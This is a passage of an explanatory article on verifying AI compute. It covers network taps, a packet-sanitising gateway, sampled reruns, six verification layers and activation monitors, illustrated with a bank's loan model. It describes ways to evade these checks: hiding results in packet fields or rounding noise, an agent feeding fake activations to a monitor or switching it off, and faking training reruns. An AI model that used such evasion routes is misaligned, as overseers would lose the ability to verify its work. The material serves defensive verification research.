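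The regulator would learn very little about the loan model's calculations from the card. A 13-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, so its arithmetic never crosses the network. Many network cards can read a GPU's memory directly, but the data may travel through other parts of the server that a skilled operator could tamper with. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which keeps intruders out of the GPU's memory, also blocked such reads by other companies' devices, so it would block this type of card too.

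Suitable cards are on sale and handle up to 800 gigabits a second, and an operator can replace one maker's card with another's. The verification software is much less mature. Large cloud companies have also built their own network hardware and encryption around their existing cards, so changing would be expensive.

### Taps on the cables

A *network tap* copies the data that passes along a cable. The simplest kind is an optical splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light goes down each. It contains no software or chips, and both sides can check it with a microscope.

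*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, builds a whole inspection system around taps. If the bank's model ran in a data centre with such a system, one loan application would go through these steps:

1. The application comes in and the score goes out over the same cable. A tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, and calculates a hash of each small batch of data. It doesn't need to know what the data means.
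2. Only the hashes go to the inspector. The operator receives a copy of that outgoing line through a splitter and calculates the same hashes itself, which confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which request.
4. Days or years later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed-off group of computers inside the data centre. If the data is missing or produces a different hash, the operator has failed the test.
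5. At least three small clusters of computers rerun the calculation and compare the result with the recorded output. The operator trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. They also apply the agreed rules, such as whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If the clusters agree, a very short verdict goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and people investigate.

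Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and the inspector doesn't even have to trust the GPUs in its own cluster. A small, simple device gives a GPU the application but not the recorded score, then compares the GPU's score with the recorded one. A tampered GPU could not fake a match, because it would have no access to the recorded score.

The weak point is the network cable, because an operator could smuggle out the results of forbidden work in ordinary traffic, for example by hiding them in unused parts of each data packet or in the gaps between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this. The gateway sits between the data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. It overwrites the parts of each packet that could hide a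 message and forwards packets on a fixed schedule.

Some of those parts have to contain random numbers, because predictable ones would help hackers. But whoever picked the numbers could hide a message in them. The design has the operator and the inspector each commit to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result when the gateway combines the two. If one side commits to 1011 and the other to 0110, the gateway writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match, which gives 1101.

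Nobody has yet validated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They point out that other researchers have built devices that clean up packets at that higher speed, and they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The working draft is at an even earlier stage, and Cankaya published it partly so that specialists would point out its flaws.

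### How many records should the inspector check?

Suppose that one record in 1,000 is false, and that the inspector picks *n* of them at random after the operator has committed to them all. Each pick has a 0.999 chance of landing on a true record, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Records checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
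| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. The designers therefore expect checking to stay affordable as data centres grow. The bank scores about 300,000 applications a month, so 3,000 checks would cover about 1% of a month's work. As with sampled proofs, though, if only a handful of scores were altered, the checks would probably miss them.

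The draft accepts this weakness because it assumes a *covert adversary*, one that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Such an adversary weighs what it could gain against the chance and consequences of being caught. This describes a state that wants to preserve a treaty or a bank that wants to keep its licence better than it describes an AI agent, which may lose nothing when an inspector finds out next month what it did today.

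The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record when it examines one. If checks detected only half of the false records they examined, 3,000 checks would have only a 78% chance of catching at least one.

### What if an honest rerun gives a different answer?

False alarms are just as much of a problem. If rounding made one honest record in 1,000 fail to match its rerun, 3,000 checks of an honest operator would produce about three alarms on average, and at least one 95% of the time. The inspector could not tell this operator from one that had falsified one record in 1,000.

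The inspector could ignore small differences, but the operator could then use them to hide information in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest hidden channel that would remain after their gateway cleaned up the traffic.

A better solution is to make the rerun match exactly. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact model, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions, and how many requests each chip handled together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, the inspector can repeat the additions in their original order and get the same rounding, even on a different type of chip. Cankaya has shown this with a language model of 4 billion parameters, using software he had not yet optimized. Cankaya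 and colleagues add that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that gives identical results however many requests a chip handles together, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Even then, a mismatch would not prove that the operator had cheated, because a bit might have flipped or the checking software might have a bug. If the inspector treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it accepted every excuse, the operator could cheat and blame the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, closer inspection and a temporary shutdown of the machines. The two sides would have to agree on such steps in advance, and the draft leaves open what they should be.

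An exact match does not rule out cheating either. Baker and colleagues describe an operator who secretly trains a forbidden model, then submits an innocent-looking training program that overwrites the model's numbers with ones prepared earlier, so the rerun would still match. To catch this, an inspector could examine the code, require a random starting point for training, or test whether each saved version of the model had memorised the data it was supposed to have just seen. Experiments support some of these tests, but nobody knows which combination would be enough.

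### Six layers

Baker and colleagues compare hardware like this with other ways of checking a state's AI work. They believe that each of six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance with an agreement by itself:

| Layer | What the inspector would learn from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | Serious security problems that nobody has solved |
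| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, combined with reruns | Power use, compared with what the declared work should need | Imprecise, and needs trusted clusters for the reruns |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
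| Intelligence agencies | Human sources and intercepted messages | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to confirm |

The first layer works inside the chip, the next two work outside it, and the last three rely on people. The chip's own records would be the most precise, because every other layer has to infer what the chip did from indirect evidence. But the paper describes the first layer's security as unsolved.

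Some of their reasons also apply to attestation. Researchers have broken TEEs, and the inspector may not trust the chip's manufacturer or owner. The authors add that chipmakers seldom invite outside laboratories to attack their products before release, and that some flaws are in the circuits themselves, so no update can remove them. Replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

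Most of these problems affect separate devices too, and the authors admit that dedicated security chips also have a poor record. Their main argument for separation is commercial. When the same chip does the AI work and checks it, better security may mean a slower chip or a later release, and customers buy AI chips for speed. A separate device can be slow, simple and open to inspection without making the AI chip worse. This is a much better argument than BRIK64's comparison to a fire alarm in a furnace, because it doesn't depend on one fault disabling both the AI and its checker. But it does depend on manufacturers' priorities, and a manufacturer that put security first could weaken it. The authors also accept that existing chips may turn out to be secure enough.

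The layers that rely on people need no new technology and could start first. Training a leading model involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. These layers would also protect the hardware, because an operator would need staff to tamper with thousands of taps, and any of them might report it. But a state could confine the secret to a small, closely watched group, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will know what the operator is doing.

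One layer can also interfere with another. If AI chips encrypt everything they send each other, as some security features require, a tap between them records nothing useful unless the operator shares the keys.

This scheme covers thousands of AI chips running for months, so the bank's server is far too small for it. The comparison is still useful to the bank's regulator, who could interview loan officers long before she could buy a tap.

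### What can a tap not see?

A tap on the data centre's outside link records a model's inputs and outputs, but not its *activations*, the numbers the model calculates in between. A loan model might refuse two applicants with the same low score, one because of her income and the other because of her address, and give "insufficient income" as the reason both times. The tap would record the same outputs for both, but a monitor that read the activations might detect the difference.

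The simplest monitor of this kind takes the activations from one layer of the model, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its developers choose the weights using examples where they already know the answer. Suppose the loan model has 13 billion parameters and 5,120 activations in each layer. The model does roughly 13 billion multiplications for every token it reads or writes, and the monitor adds 5,120, or one for every 2.5 million the model does.

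The monitor needs so little compute only because the GPU has already calculated the activations. On separate hardware, it would have to either run the whole model again, which takes about as much compute as the original run, or get the activations from the model's server, at about 10 kilobytes per token for one layer. A fast network could carry that much data, but the monitor would then depend on the server to send the real activations. An agent in control of the server could send fake ones that look harmless.

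Taps between GPUs would help with the largest models, which run on many chips and pass activations between them. But links between neighbouring GPUs carry on the order of a terabyte a second, and manufacturers keep some of the designs secret. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping these links would require redesigning or modifying the hardware. Links between servers are easier to tap and about ten times slower, but they reveal less. The bank's model runs on a single GPU, so it would never send its activations over either kind of link.

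A bank must therefore choose between a checker that can read the model's internal numbers and one that the model's server cannot reach. Baker and colleagues weigh a similar choice between records made inside a chip and measurements made outside it. They conclude that outside measurements best suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

Sampling could give the bank some of the benefits of both immediate monitoring and separate hardware. The bank could run the activation monitor next to the model for every application, so that it could stop a suspicious score at once. The server would record the monitor's result and a compressed copy of the activations, which *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests as optional extra evidence. Later, a separate cluster would rerun a random sample of applications, calculate the activations itself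 and repeat the monitor's test. If an agent had switched the monitor off or fed it false numbers for one application in 1,000, 3,000 reruns would probably reveal the tampering. The reruns would miss flaws in the monitor's design, because they repeat the same test.

### Cost, delay and privacy

The designers have set limits on cost, but they don't yet have prices. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would accept a 1 to 2% rise in costs in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. The target in Cankaya's draft is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

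Checking data closer to the chip takes much more computing power and storage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the data on an NVIDIA H100's link to the rest of the server would take about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power. The figure is about 3% for the links between GPUs and about 11% for the GPU's own memory. A tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. The link to customers carries far less data, which is one reason Cankaya and colleagues put their gateway there.

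The gateway would delay traffic by some hundredths of a second. A loan officer wouldn't notice, but GPUs that exchange data thousands of times a second would slow down badly, which is another reason to keep the gateway off the links between GPUs. Verification results take much longer, because a sampled rerun may happen weeks after the bank has refused the applicant, too late to stop a bad decision.

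The tap designs seem strongest on privacy, because customers' data stays in the data centre and the inspector receives only hashes. But the operator has to keep the original data, or be able to recreate it exactly, for as long as the agreement lasts. For the bank, this could mean storing years of payslips and account statements, which would be a tempting target for thieves.

The clusters that do the reruns are an even greater risk because computers that the inspector built and programmed would handle the operator's model and its customers' data. A cluster could also use deliberate failures to leak one bit at a time, withholding agreement to signal "yes" and giving it to signal "no". The draft would therefore limit how many failures the two sides tolerate before they investigate.

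### Machines without a tap

These designs cover only machines fitted with the extra hardware. Critics object that a state could sign an agreement, let inspectors into its known data centres, and do the forbidden work in a secret one.

Cankaya and colleagues don't dispute this and put undeclared hardware outside the scope of their work. Baker and colleagues offer more of an answer. Inspectors could follow a random sample of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, using cameras and serial numbers that are hard to forge. Satellite photographs might reveal large secret buildings, and a whistleblower might reveal a small one. Chips already in use would be difficult to trace. A chip inside one of Petrie and colleagues' sealed enclosures could require an up-to-date licence to run, but this would solve the problem only once older chips had become too weak to matter.

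Where a data centre has taps, they close part of a gap that attestation and proofs of computation leave open. If the bank ran a second, undeclared model on the same server, the regulator would have a hash of every decision that model sent out, and the bank would have to account for each one. The tap would still not detect secret work that sent nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues claim only to stop an operator from getting the results of such work out of the building. An inspector would need other evidence, such as the server's power use, to detect the work itself.

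Tracking chips would do little to help the bank's regulator, because many credit models can run on an ordinary laptop and no treaty is likely to track laptops. If she suspected the bank was discarding applications from certain streets before they reached the approved model, she could compare the number of applicants with the number of scores the tap had recorded, or ask the bank's staff.
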